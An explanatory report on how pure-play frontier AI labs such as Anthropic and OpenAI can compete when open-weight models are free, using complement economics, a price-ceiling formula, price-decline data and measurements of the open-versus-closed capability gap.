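# Competitive strategy for frontier AI labs that do not sell complements

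## Complements, and the AI developers that sell none

A frontier lab is a developer whose best AI models are among the most capable in the world. Some of these labs belong to companies with other large businesses. Google, for example, earns most of its money from advertising and also rents out computing power. Others are pure-play labs, which earn nearly all their revenue from their own models. Anthropic is the clearest case and OpenAI comes close. Pure-play labs are in an awkward position because other developers publish capable models that anyone can download for free. Business economists have long asked whether a company can earn a lasting profit when a rival's product is free, and two older ideas help with this question. One is about products that people buy together, and the other is about who profits from an invention.

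### What a frontier lab sells

A trained language model consists of a design and a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers, at great expense. After that the developer no longer needs the training data, as the software consultancy Scott Logic explains in *The Rise of Open Weights*, and each use of the model costs a minute fraction of what the training did. Like a film studio, a lab therefore spends heavily before the first sale and little on each sale afterwards, although the total cost of the chips that serve a popular model is still large.

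Labs sell the use of a model in several forms. The simplest is the API, which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back. The lab bills by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the list price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 model as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 1,000-token summary of a 20,000-token document would cost 25 cents. Many individuals pay a flat monthly subscription instead. Agents, programs in which a model works through a long task on its own, are a growing part of the business. Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Code, its agent for writing software, had passed $2.5 billion in annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) by early 2026, with more than half coming from businesses.

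All this assumes that customers depend on the lab for access to its model. With a closed model they do, because the weights stay on servers that the developer controls or licenses. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough chips can run the model, alter it or, if the licence allows, charge others for running it. This is less than "open source" would mean, because most open-weight developers do not release their training data.

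Open weights may be free to download, but the chips needed to run them are expensive. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it impractical to run locally, as the industry analysts at RedMonk note in *How to Think About Open Weight Models*. Most customers for a model of that size will pay somebody to host it. Developers also differ in how open they are. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places them on a scale from documentation for a closed API to fully downloadable weights. Licences can differ even between versions of the same model. RedMonk reports that Alibaba put a standard open-source licence on the 27-billion-parameter version of its Qwen 3.8-Max, but commercial restrictions on the 2.4-trillion-parameter version.

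### Why companies want other companies' products to be cheap

A complement is a product that people buy more of when another product gets cheaper. If flights to Miami get cheaper, more people go, and Miami's hotels fill up. A substitute is a product that people buy less of when another gets cheaper, as when cheap beef takes customers from chicken farmers. Both examples come from *Strategy Letter V* (2002), in which Joel Spolsky, a programmer and software entrepreneur, applied the idea to the computer industry.

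The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose a lab's model uses $2 of chip time to review a contract, and the lab charges another $6. Firms will then pay only for reviews worth at least $8 to them. If an equally good model becomes free, they will pay for every review worth at least $2. The company that sells chip time will do far more business and can perhaps raise its price, but the lab will lose its $6 per review. A free model is thus a complement to the chip seller's product and a substitute for the lab's.

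Spolsky argued that companies try to make this happen. It is in their interest to push the price of their complements down to what he called the commodity price, which results when many sellers offer indistinguishable goods. IBM published the interfaces of its personal computer so that other firms could make add-in cards for it, and cheap cards helped to sell computers. Microsoft then applied the same strategy to the computer itself. It supplied IBM's operating system under a non-exclusive licence, sold the same system to the firms that cloned IBM's machine, and prospered as competition among them drove down the price of a PC. Spolsky mainly wanted to explain why large companies paid programmers to write software and then gave it away. IBM, for example, was becoming a consulting business, and free software left its clients with more money for consultants.

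In *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI*, Gee (2026) applies the argument to AI and calls it "layer defense". His precedent is Intel in 1995. Intel had about 85% of the processor market, so cutting processor prices to sell more computers would have reduced its margin on nearly every chip it sold. Instead, it made motherboards, took about 15% of that market, and forced the other makers to match its low prices. Gee sees Nvidia's $26 billion commitment to open-weight models as the same move, because customers who pay a closed lab have less to spend on chips.

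However, giving a model away is not profitable for every company that sells a complement. The company that trains the model bears the whole cost and gets back only its own share of the extra demand. Nvidia, as the leading supplier of AI chips, can expect a large share. A cloud company can expect a smaller one, because competing clouds can host the same weights. RedMonk quotes Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, as saying, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away."

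Spolsky himself added a qualification that matters more to the labs, which is that buyers weigh the time it takes to install a product, retrain people and convert existing work, as well as its price. He could move a hard drive from an IBM computer to a Dell and it worked at once. But people stayed with Microsoft Office even though StarOffice was free, because switching was a nuisance. Much of the disagreement about the future of AI labs is about whether replacing a model is as easy as moving that hard drive or as much trouble as changing office software.

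### Who profits from an invention

In *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece asked why innovating firms so often earn little from an innovation while customers, imitators and other companies profit from it. His standard example, set out in a later version of the paper, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, is the CAT scanner. The British company EMI invented it and introduced it in the United States in 1973. General Electric began taking orders for a rival machine in 1976. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead, and it left the business soon afterwards, although its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention in 1979.

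Teece explains such cases by how easily others can copy the invention. Patents help less than people suppose, because rivals can often design around them. Secrecy works only if a firm can sell the product while keeping the technology hidden. Coca-Cola has done this with its syrup, but a mathematical procedure such as the simplex algorithm is almost impossible to protect. When copying is hard, the inventor has time to fix its other weaknesses. Otherwise, who profits depends on complementary assets, the other things a firm needs to profit from the invention, such as factories, sales channels and repair services.

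Some complementary assets are generic. Ordinary equipment can make running shoes, so the inventor of a new shoe can hire a factory without giving up much of the profit. Other assets are specialized to the invention, and their owners can demand a large share. Hospitals that bought EMI's scanner needed extensive training and servicing, which EMI could not provide. Its competitors General Electric and Technicare already had the service staff, and hospitals knew both companies.

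Complementary assets matter less while companies are still trying out designs, because the best design wins customers. Once buyers settle on a dominant design, competition shifts to price, and companies that can produce and distribute cheaply have the advantage.

An AI lab falls between the two ends of Teece's scale. A closed model offers the kind of secrecy he describes, since customers use it without seeing the weights, but a rival can train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. A lab also needs complementary assets, such as chips to serve its customers and channels to reach them, and other companies own many of both. By October 2026, Anthropic had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Some of its suppliers, including Google, also build competing models. Teece warned about this arrangement, in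 which the partner that provides a scarce asset can also imitate the product.

Spolsky's complement is easy to confuse with Teece's complementary asset. A complement is a separate product whose sales rise when models get cheaper, while a complementary asset is anything that helps a firm make money from its model. Cloud computing can be both. A pure-play lab by definition has no large business in complements, but it can build complementary assets, and most of its strategic options are ways to do so.

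### What pays for the models

The main developers differ a good deal in where their money comes from.

| Developer | What mainly pays for its models | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Open |
| Alphabet (Google) | Advertising, cloud computing | Best models closed, smaller ones open |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing, business software | Mostly hosts other developers' models |
| Alibaba | Online retail, cloud computing | Mixed |
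| Meta | Advertising | Open until 2025, flagship now closed |
| Anthropic | Model sales, investors | Closed |
| OpenAI | Model sales, investors, some advertising | Best models closed, some open |
| Moonshot | Model sales, investors, state support | Open, with a stricter licence since Kimi K3 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Model sales, investors, state support | Mostly open |
| MiniMax | Consumer apps and model sales, investors | Mostly open |
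| Mistral | Model sales and services to businesses, investors | Mixed |

Chips are the clearest example of a complement, since nobody can run a model without them. Advertising is a weaker example. Cheap models may help Meta keep people on its apps, but RedMonk describes Google's and Meta's advertising profits chiefly as a subsidy that lets them develop models without needing the models to make money. Either way, a pure-play lab faces a competitor that can afford to charge less. Google is harder to classify because cheap models help its cloud business but hurt it when they undercut its own closed models.

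A company's source of income does not determine whether it publishes model weights. Meta still earns most of its revenue from advertising, yet it introduced its Muse Spark model in 2026 without releasing the weights. Moonshot and Zhipu have no large complementary business and publish theirs anyway. Xu and colleagues point out that Alibaba charges for hosting its open models, and Moonshot and Zhipu can do the same. China also helps to subsidize both companies through vehicles such as an $8 billion national AI fund. RedMonk doubts that the economics of such start-ups are secure and suggests that this may be why some developers have moved back towards closed licences. Income does not fully predict companies' public positions either. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that dozens of firms, including OpenAI but not Anthropic, signed a letter supporting open-weight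 models in July 2026.

OpenAI is the developer most likely to change category. It began selling advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and had more than 100,000 advertisers by the autumn, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In early December, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said annualized advertising revenue had been $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after a spike on Cyber Monday (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). OpenAI's total annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in Ammon News' *OpenAI's annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*. Advertising therefore brought in about 4% of revenue, or 6% at the holiday peak. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising,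 subscriptions, enterprise products and the API as the company's sources of revenue, but not devices.

Even that 4% differs somewhat from Meta's advertising income. People open Instagram to see other people's posts, and would still do so if Meta had no language model. They open ChatGPT to use the model, so an equally good free chatbot could take away its audience as well as its subscribers. For now OpenAI belongs with the pure-play labs, though it has a small but fast-growing hedge.

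### What would count as a durable advantage

Investors call a lasting protection against competitors a moat. The word is often used loosely, so this section applies a stricter test, under which a lab has a durable advantage if it earns returns above its cost of capital across several generations of models. The cost of capital is the return investors could expect elsewhere at similar risk. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion developing a model, its investors require 15% a year, and the model sells for one year before something better replaces it. After paying for the chips and staff that serve its customers, the lab must make $11.5 billion from that model to break even in the economic sense. Anything above that is an excess return, which the lab must earn on several successive models to pass the test, because one good generation could reflect luck or a temporary shortage of capable models. Developers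 now release new models every few months, so several generations may span only two or three years, which makes the test undemanding by the standards of most industries.

A high market share does not show that a lab will keep its customers. AllMind reports that Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 495 American business decision-makers in November 2025 and put Anthropic's share of business spending on language models at 40%, up from 12% in 2023. The rise is a reasonable sign of a good product, but it also shows how quickly spending can shift between suppliers, and it could shift again.

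Fast growth is similarly weak evidence that a lab can defend its prices later. EMI's scanner also sold well at first, before EMI lost the market to competitors. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times that of a year earlier, according to figures in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. That growth shows that customers want the product now, but several suppliers can grow at once in a market expanding this fast, and none of them has yet had to defend its prices in a mature market.

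A lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, is even weaker evidence. In June 2026 the financial data firm PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic 9.0 out of 10 for "moat durability", citing a 10.6-point lead over OpenAI on a programming test. By late October Mowshowitz was writing that in the third quarter Anthropic's models had weakened for a time relative to its rivals' models, and that its growth had slowed.

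Current losses do not prove that a lab without complements cannot be profitable in the long run, since a lab pays for its next model before that model earns anything. Short of a long record of profits, the best evidence would be whether a lab can hold its prices after a comparable open-weight model appears, and whether its customers stay while a competitor has the better product.

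## How a free model limits what a closed model can charge

When a company publishes a model's weights, other companies can host the model, running it on rented chips and charging customers by the token. Hosts of the same model offer nearly the same product, so they compete mainly on price. Suppose a set of chips costs $30 an hour to rent and processes 100 million tokens an hour, or 30 cents per million tokens. If a host charges 60 cents, another can take its customers by charging 50, and the price can keep falling until it covers little more than the chips.

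Other hosts can start competing with a free model's developer within days. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, by the Chinese financial journalist 张, reports figures from the research group Epoch AI on GLM 5.3 Flash, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. On August 26, 2026, Zhipu published the weights and began selling access at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers choose among models and hosts. The first rival host appeared within hours, and there were 12 after a day. By September 15 there were 26, eight of which charged less than Zhipu. Use of the model grew 17% over the period, but Zhipu's share of it on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%. OpenRouter's customers can change hosts unusually easily, so this is probably close to the fastest that such competition gets.

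For Zhipu, those 26 hosts were competitors. For a company that sells or rents out chips, they would have been customers.

The price does not always fall to cost. Zhipu's gross margin on its API, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, was 24.6% in the first half of 2026. By the same figures, DeepSeek's margin on its V4 models is 70% to 80%, partly because it runs them so efficiently. The market price has to cover the costs of less efficient hosts too, so DeepSeek keeps the difference between that price and its own lower costs.

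An open model can limit what a closed lab charges even if the lab's customers never use it. It does this by improving their outside option (economists' term for a buyer's best alternative to a deal). A firm that pays a lab $1 million a year, but could get equally good work from a company hosting an open model for $400,000, can ask for a discount without switching. The industry analyst Patience (2026) writes in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". A small market share for open models is therefore weak evidence that closed labs can charge what they like.

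### The most a closed lab can charge

How much an open model limits a closed model's price depends on the task. Suppose a buyer can use either a closed model (c) or an open one (o) for a task. Let p be a model's cost per task, q its chance of success, and V the value of success to the buyer. Let s be the cost of switching to the open model, and t the extra amount the buyer would pay for a supplier it trusts more.

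The closed model is worth q_c V − p_c + t to this buyer. The open model is worth q_o V − p_o − s. The buyer stays with the closed model as long as the first amount is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to:

p_c ≤ p_o + (q_c − q_o)V + s + t

The lab can charge up to the price of the open model, plus the value of its own higher success rate, plus whatever switching and trust are worth. These amounts are per task, so a one-off switching cost is divided by the number of tasks that follow. A $50,000 migration adds 5 cents per task for a buyer with a million tasks and $5 for a buyer with 10,000.

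Suppose the open model costs $0.50 per task and succeeds 70% of the time, the closed model succeeds 80% of the time, and switching costs and trust don't affect the buyer's choice. If success is worth $2, as it might be for sorting a customer's complaint, the extra ten percentage points are worth $0.20, so the lab can charge at most $0.70. If success is worth $200, as it might be for fixing a software bug, they are worth $20, so the lab can charge at most $20.50. If the closed model costs $0.60 per task to run, the lab can make at most $0.10 on the first task and $19.90 on the second.

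A lab therefore wants to charge different buyers different amounts, which is hard to do with one model at one price. At $20.50 it would lose all the low-value tasks, and at $0.70 it would give up nearly all the profit on the valuable ones. Labs partly do this by selling a range of models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that a single vendor's prices could differ 200-fold, and estimated that this was at least ten times the difference in cost.

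Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026) cites a September report by the research firm Rhodium, in which leading Chinese models mostly completed a standard task for $0.04 to $0.50, while Anthropic's strongest Claude models cost about $2 to $4. If the Claude model has the ten-point advantage from the example and the open model costs $0.50, a buyer should pay $2 only when success is worth at least $15, and $4 only when it is worth at least $35. Plenty of programming and legal work is worth well over these amounts, but most routine sorting and summarizing is worth less.

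### Failures, second attempts and rival labs

In the formula, a failure is worth nothing, but many failures do damage. If a model deletes the wrong records, someone has to restore them. When each failure costs the buyer an amount L, the middle term becomes (q_c − q_o)(V + L), because the better model succeeds more often and does harm less often. For the $200 task, a failure that costs another $200 to fix would raise the ceiling from $20.50 to $40.50.

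The lab can charge less when mistakes are cheap to fix, as when the buyer can tell at once whether a program works and run the model again if it doesn't. At 50 cents a try and a 70% chance of success each time, the open model costs an average of 71 cents per success. The closed model needs 1.25 tries on average, so the lab can charge at most 57 cents a try, whether success is worth $2 or $200. This assumes that each try is independent of the others. But a model that fails at a hard task will often fail at it again, so the true ceiling for work that is easy to check lies between 57 cents and the original figure.

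The formula also leaves out speed, privacy and legal restrictions on what a firm may use. These could in principle go into s or t, but they are hard to quantify. The formula also assumes that the open model is worth using. If the open model never succeeds at a task, the buyer's alternative is to leave the task undone or give it to a person, and the open model's price is irrelevant.

A buyer can compare a lab's model with every other model on the market, open or closed. Each alternative sets a ceiling on the lab's price, and the lab can charge no more than the lowest ceiling. Suppose a rival lab sells a closed model that succeeds 79% of the time for $1.00 per task. For the $200 task, this lowers the most the first lab can charge from $20.50, the ceiling set by the open model, to $3.00. For the $2 task, the rival's model sets a ceiling of $1.02, so the open model's ceiling of $0.70 is still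 the limit. On these numbers, free models hold down the price of low-value tasks, while competition among closed labs holds down the price of high-value ones.

A rival with another source of income, such as advertising, can also push down a pure-play lab's prices without publishing any weights. According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, Meta priced its closed Muse Spark 1.1 model below most comparable models, although OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost less to run. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that other labs' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins".

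### When a developer gains from openness

Xu and colleagues built a formal model of how a developer decides whether to publish its AI model. The players are an established developer, a newcomer and a "deployer", meaning a company that builds an application on somebody else's model. In the first period, only the established developer has a model to offer. It chooses a high or low fee and how open to be, which here means how easy it makes the model to adapt. In the second period, the newcomer offers an equally capable model at the low fee, and the deployer chooses between the two.

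Openness at first brings in money, because a deployer that finds a model easy to adapt will use it more and pay more in fees. The trouble comes later. Public tools and technical details also help the deployer to adopt the newcomer's model. The established developer's protection is that the deployer has learned how its model behaves, which makes further work on that model cheaper. When both developers charge the low fee in the second period, the deployer stays if:

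kQ ≥ η

Here Q is the deployer's use of the model in the first period, k is how much each unit of use reduces later costs, and η is the developer's openness. The deployer's experience has to be worth at least as much as the help that openness gives the newcomer.

The established developer's best strategy depends on k. When k is low, the customer will be expensive to keep, so the developer is fully open, charges the high fee and accepts that the customer will leave, which Xu and colleagues call "Harvest". When k is somewhat higher, the customer is worth keeping, so the developer still charges the high fee but restricts openness ("Defend"). When k is higher still, the developer charges the low fee to encourage use, and the resulting experience lets it be fairly open without losing the customer ("Dominate").

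The most profitable level of openness can change abruptly as k rises. In one of the paper's numerical examples, where openness can range from 0 to 1.5, the formulas give full openness until k reaches about 0.19, when openness drops to about 0.3. It then rises gradually to 0.4 and jumps to about 1.1 when the developer switches to the low fee at a k of about 0.24. The developer therefore gains most from openness when customers will leave anyway or when their experience ties them firmly to the model. If deployers can take their experience to another model, the developer finds it harder to keep them, and the low-fee strategy can disappear.

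A law requiring full openness could raise prices, because a developer that could no longer keep its customers would have no reason to offer them a low fee in the first period.

The two developers in this economic model have equally capable base models, so it is little help in analysing a frontier lab with a clear lead. It also leaves out income from complements, which is Nvidia's reason for publishing. For published weights, the most doubtful assumption seems to be that a developer controls the price of its model as a hosted service however open the model is. Zhipu faced 12 competing hosts for its own model after a day. A developer that publishes everything can set a high fee, but few customers may pay it. The Harvest strategy fits better where developers share tools and documentation but keep the weights, or where customers strongly prefer to buy from the model's maker.

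### How fast prices have fallen

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes the most careful estimate of the fall in prices, which comes from Epoch AI. Epoch's researchers tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than for game-based puzzles (7- to 10-fold). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

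The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 66% per quarter at first and 32% per quarter two years later. At the initial rate, work that costs $10 when a model can first do it will cost $3.40 three months later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability only briefly, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

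Other methods give different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier estimates of about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the method. It also finds that the cost of running the newest models has been rising, because they are larger and do more reasoning for each answer. All these studies measure prices, so some of the fall may come from companies selling at a loss, though the general direction is not in doubt.

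It is much less clear how much of the fall in price is due to open models. In the science example, the expensive and cheap models were both closed models from OpenAI. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because closed models are also getting cheaper at every level of performance. This is a good reason to expect closed labs to keep many of their customers, but a weaker reason to expect high profits, because a lab that cuts its price to keep a customer earns less revenue from the same usage. Its profit depends on whether its costs fall faster than the ceiling on prices.

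Du collected 62 prices from 2020 to 2026, sorted the models into three price tiers and fitted a steady rate of decline to each. Prices halved every 1.10 years among models that cost less than $0.50 per million input tokens, and every 1.55 years among those between $0.50 and $5. There was no clear trend among the flagship models, which cost more than $5. Even the faster of these declines is less than 2-fold per year, far slower than the 13-fold yearly fall reported by Epoch AI. But Du tracked the price of tokens as models improved, whereas Epoch AI tracked the price of a fixed level of performance.

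The flat price trend for flagships comes from only 12 prices, too few to make it reliable good news for frontier labs. Some of the apparent stability also comes from how the tier is defined, because a model whose price drops below $5 no longer counts as a flagship.

Du also tested for a date when the overall trend changed, and the strongest candidate was May 2024. That month, OpenAI introduced GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, compared with $30 for the original GPT-4, and DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14. Du reads this as the start of price competition. Because a closed model and an open one came out in the same month, the test cannot separate their effects.

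Du goes further in the paper's discussion, asserting that "each major open-source release triggers measurable price reductions in closed-source competitors", but did not test this. A proper test would compare closed models' prices just before and after many open releases, using closed models with no close open rival as a control group. The best single case is DeepSeek's R1, an open reasoning model released in early 2025 at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. OpenAI launched the smaller o3-mini at $1.10 in the same quarter, which fits the claim, but it may already have planned that launch. Its full o3 model still cost $10 in the following quarter.

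Prices in 2026 fit the ceiling formula reasonably well. The investor Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that the median open-weight frontier model was only about 15% cheaper per token than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was no longer OpenAI's newest model. The cheapest open model was about 90% cheaper. RedMonk put the price of Moonshot's Kimi K3 at about a third of that of Anthropic's Fable 5, a more capable model, and half that of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which scored about the same as K3 on a leading capability index. Anthropic was therefore still asking twice the price of a seemingly comparable open model about a month after that model came out. Its customers may have seen differences that the index missed (the next section covers how to measure them), or they may have been willing to pay that much to avoid switching and to stay with a company they trusted. A month is also too short to show that the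 price will hold.

### Whether free models will keep coming

Open models can keep lowering the most that closed labs can charge only if someone keeps paying to train better ones. In 2026, 51% of the 96 models RedMonk was tracking were open in some form, so supply was plentiful. But RedMonk describes open weights as "a tactic, not a business model", and companies could stop releasing open models if the tactic stops working.

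Nvidia has the most dependable reason to keep releasing free models because it sells chips, and its $26 billion commitment is large enough to support frontier-scale training. IBM has a similar but smaller motive, since its Granite models help bring in consulting and software business. However, closed labs are among the biggest users of AI chips, so Nvidia would lose some of its best business if free models left them unable to pay for training. It gains most when models are cheap enough to be used everywhere and labs can still afford to keep buying chips.

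Meta is harder to predict. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026, four months after keeping Muse Spark closed, Meta introduced a family of small open models called Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. In October, according to Patience, Meta released Muse Wonder, its first model to rank with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and kept it closed. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and can run on two desktop computers.

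Meta was thus trying to sell its best model while giving away a lesser one. Patience points out that Meta makes no money directly from either, has no cloud business or corporate sales force, and may find that the free model is good enough for many of the buyers it wants for the paid one. Closed labs face the same difficulty with less demanding customers. The problem is smaller with demanding ones, because a company selling a frontier model has good reason to keep its free model a step behind. A wish to protect paid models may also explain why companies wait longer to publish weights. RedMonk found that Meta had gone from releasing weights on the day of announcement to delays of 96 days or more, while Chinese developers typically took 10 to 14 days. It attributes some of the American reluctance to fear of distillation. Anthropic, by contrast, says it keeps its weights closed because people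 could misuse a powerful model without safeguards.

The Chinese start-ups have used open weights partly as a substitute for a sales force. An American engineer can start using a Chinese model through an American cloud company without the model's developer having to sign a customer. But the developer may not get paid, since Rhodium found that cloud platforms usually pay no licence fee to host these models. Training the next model is still expensive. MiniMax spent 2.5 times its revenue on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu, and investors cover such shortfalls. They valued DeepSeek at about $163 per dollar of annualized revenue, compared with $21 for Anthropic, which makes sense only if they expect today's free use to turn into income.

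Moonshot has begun trying to collect some of that income. It published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026 under a licence that requires companies to sign a separate commercial agreement if they sell access to hosted models and have more than $20 million in annualized revenue. 张 cites a Reuters report that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earned from K3 services. *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs analysts thought other Chinese labs might do the same. Moonshot may struggle to enforce its terms, because the law is unsettled on whether copyright covers model weights.

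Even if a fee of this kind succeeds, it would help closed labs only modestly. A host that charged $0.50 per task just to cover its costs would need to charge about $0.71 if it owed 30% of its revenue. The ceiling for the $2 task in the earlier example would rise from $0.70 to $0.91, which matters a lot to a lab selling cheap work in bulk, but the ceiling for the $200 task would rise only from $20.50 to $20.71. Buyers could also avoid the fee by running K3 themselves or choosing a model with a looser licence, so one developer cannot raise the ceiling much on its own.

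A government could weaken this limit on prices by restricting which open models companies can use. In July 2026 the White House raised the possibility of banning American companies from using Chinese models, and RedMonk notes that nearly all of the year's largest and best open models were Chinese. A ban would leave American buyers with only the open models that Meta, Nvidia and a few others chose to publish.

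If labs stopped releasing new open models, closed labs would still have to compete with the old ones. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and the chips to run them will probably keep getting cheaper. But the open models would stop improving. If the open model in the example stayed at a 70% success rate while the closed model rose to 95%, the ceiling would rise from $20.50 to $50.50 for the $200 task, but only to $1.00 for the $2 task. Existing open models would be enough to keep prices low for simple work.

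## Measuring the capability gap and the revenue at risk

The most a closed lab can charge differs from task to task, so a price list is little help in judging how exposed a particular lab is. An analyst has to estimate how far open models trail the lab's own, compare what the models cost for the same work, and then work out how much revenue customers could take elsewhere or use to bargain for a discount.

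### The gap in months and in points

The gap in points is how much higher the best closed model scores today than the best open one. The gap in months is how long ago the best closed model scored what the best open one scores now. Buyers pay for differences in quality, so the gap in points bears more directly on price. A lab can use the gap in months to estimate roughly how long it can sell a new ability before a free model matches it.

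Epoch AI measures how far open models trail closed ones, in time and in points, using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the gap averaged 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

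The lag depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and treated an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0), which was then eight months old, but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five months old. Because the uncertainty range for K2.6 ran from 148 to 159, the more generous 5% rule could treat it as level with Gemini 3 Pro or something newer.

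In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months and about 7 points. The increase to four months is smaller than the difference between the two rules, so it is weak evidence that closed labs are increasing their lead.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives more recent estimates for particular abilities, with a lag of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity (October 2026) and about 7 months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of IKEA furniture assembly (September 2026). These lags are longer than the four-month average from May, but they cover a much narrower range of abilities.

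### Short tests and long work

Estimates of how far Zhipu's GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, trails closed models range from about three to seven months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds a lag of 3.4 months, measured from the earliest date on which any closed model had scored as high on a widely used index. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged the model's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. AISI, its British counterpart, found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cybersecurity tasks, but only as well as the seven-month-old Opus 4.5 on longer exercises.

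AISI's comparison is the most informative of these, because one institute tested the same model in the same field and mainly changed the length of the task. Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 98%, and a single wrong step ruins the result. They score almost the same on a one-step test, but on a 50-step task the first succeeds 61% of the time and the second 36%. Real agents can often notice and fix their mistakes, so the gap is usually smaller.

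Easy tests also hide differences between models because, once every good model scores close to 100%, a better one can't score much higher. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the gap between top models is shrinking and that models are improving faster than the tests built to measure them. Some of the apparent narrowing may therefore come from tests that have become too easy.

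Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has responded by making its Intelligence Index harder. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. One of the most heavily weighted tests, AA-Briefcase, has 91 tasks from simulated multi-week business projects. The model gets spreadsheets, emails and interview transcripts, and has up to 500 turns to produce the finished files without using the internet.

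Harder tests can change the gap even when the models stay the same. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 61 and Moonshot's open Kimi K3 a score of 57. On a later version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3* gives them 51 and 44, which widens the gap from 4 points to 7. A comparison between the two models is therefore meaningful only if both scores come from the same version of the index.

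The gap in points can also change within a day. On June 16, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the best open models at 44 and Claude Opus 4.8, the best closed model that customers could then buy, at 56. In data that yaroslavvb collected a day later, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, cutting the gap from 12 points to 5. An average over several months, like Epoch's, is a better guide than the gap on any one day.

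By November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, which uses a separate scale called the Progress Index, ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 341 points. Models from eight other developers scored between 318 and 327. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, buyers would lose the best large open model but could still choose from eight developers whose models score slightly lower.

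### What the models cost for the same work

A model's token price is a poor guide to what a job will cost, because models use very different numbers of tokens to do the same job. Reasoning models write long working notes before they answer, and the customer pays for those too. Agents also resend the same documents to the model at every step. Labs charge less for this repeated text, known as cached input, but the volume can be large. Artificial Analysis therefore multiplies the tokens a model uses on the index by their prices, allows for caching, and reports an average cost per task.

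Token prices can be a misleading guide to what a model costs to use. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the same list prices for input and output tokens, and Anthropic charged less for cached input, at $0.25 per million tokens against OpenAI's $1.00. Yet Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) found that the two models had the same score and that Astra cost about 40% as much per task. Since none of Astra's prices were lower, it must have used far fewer tokens.

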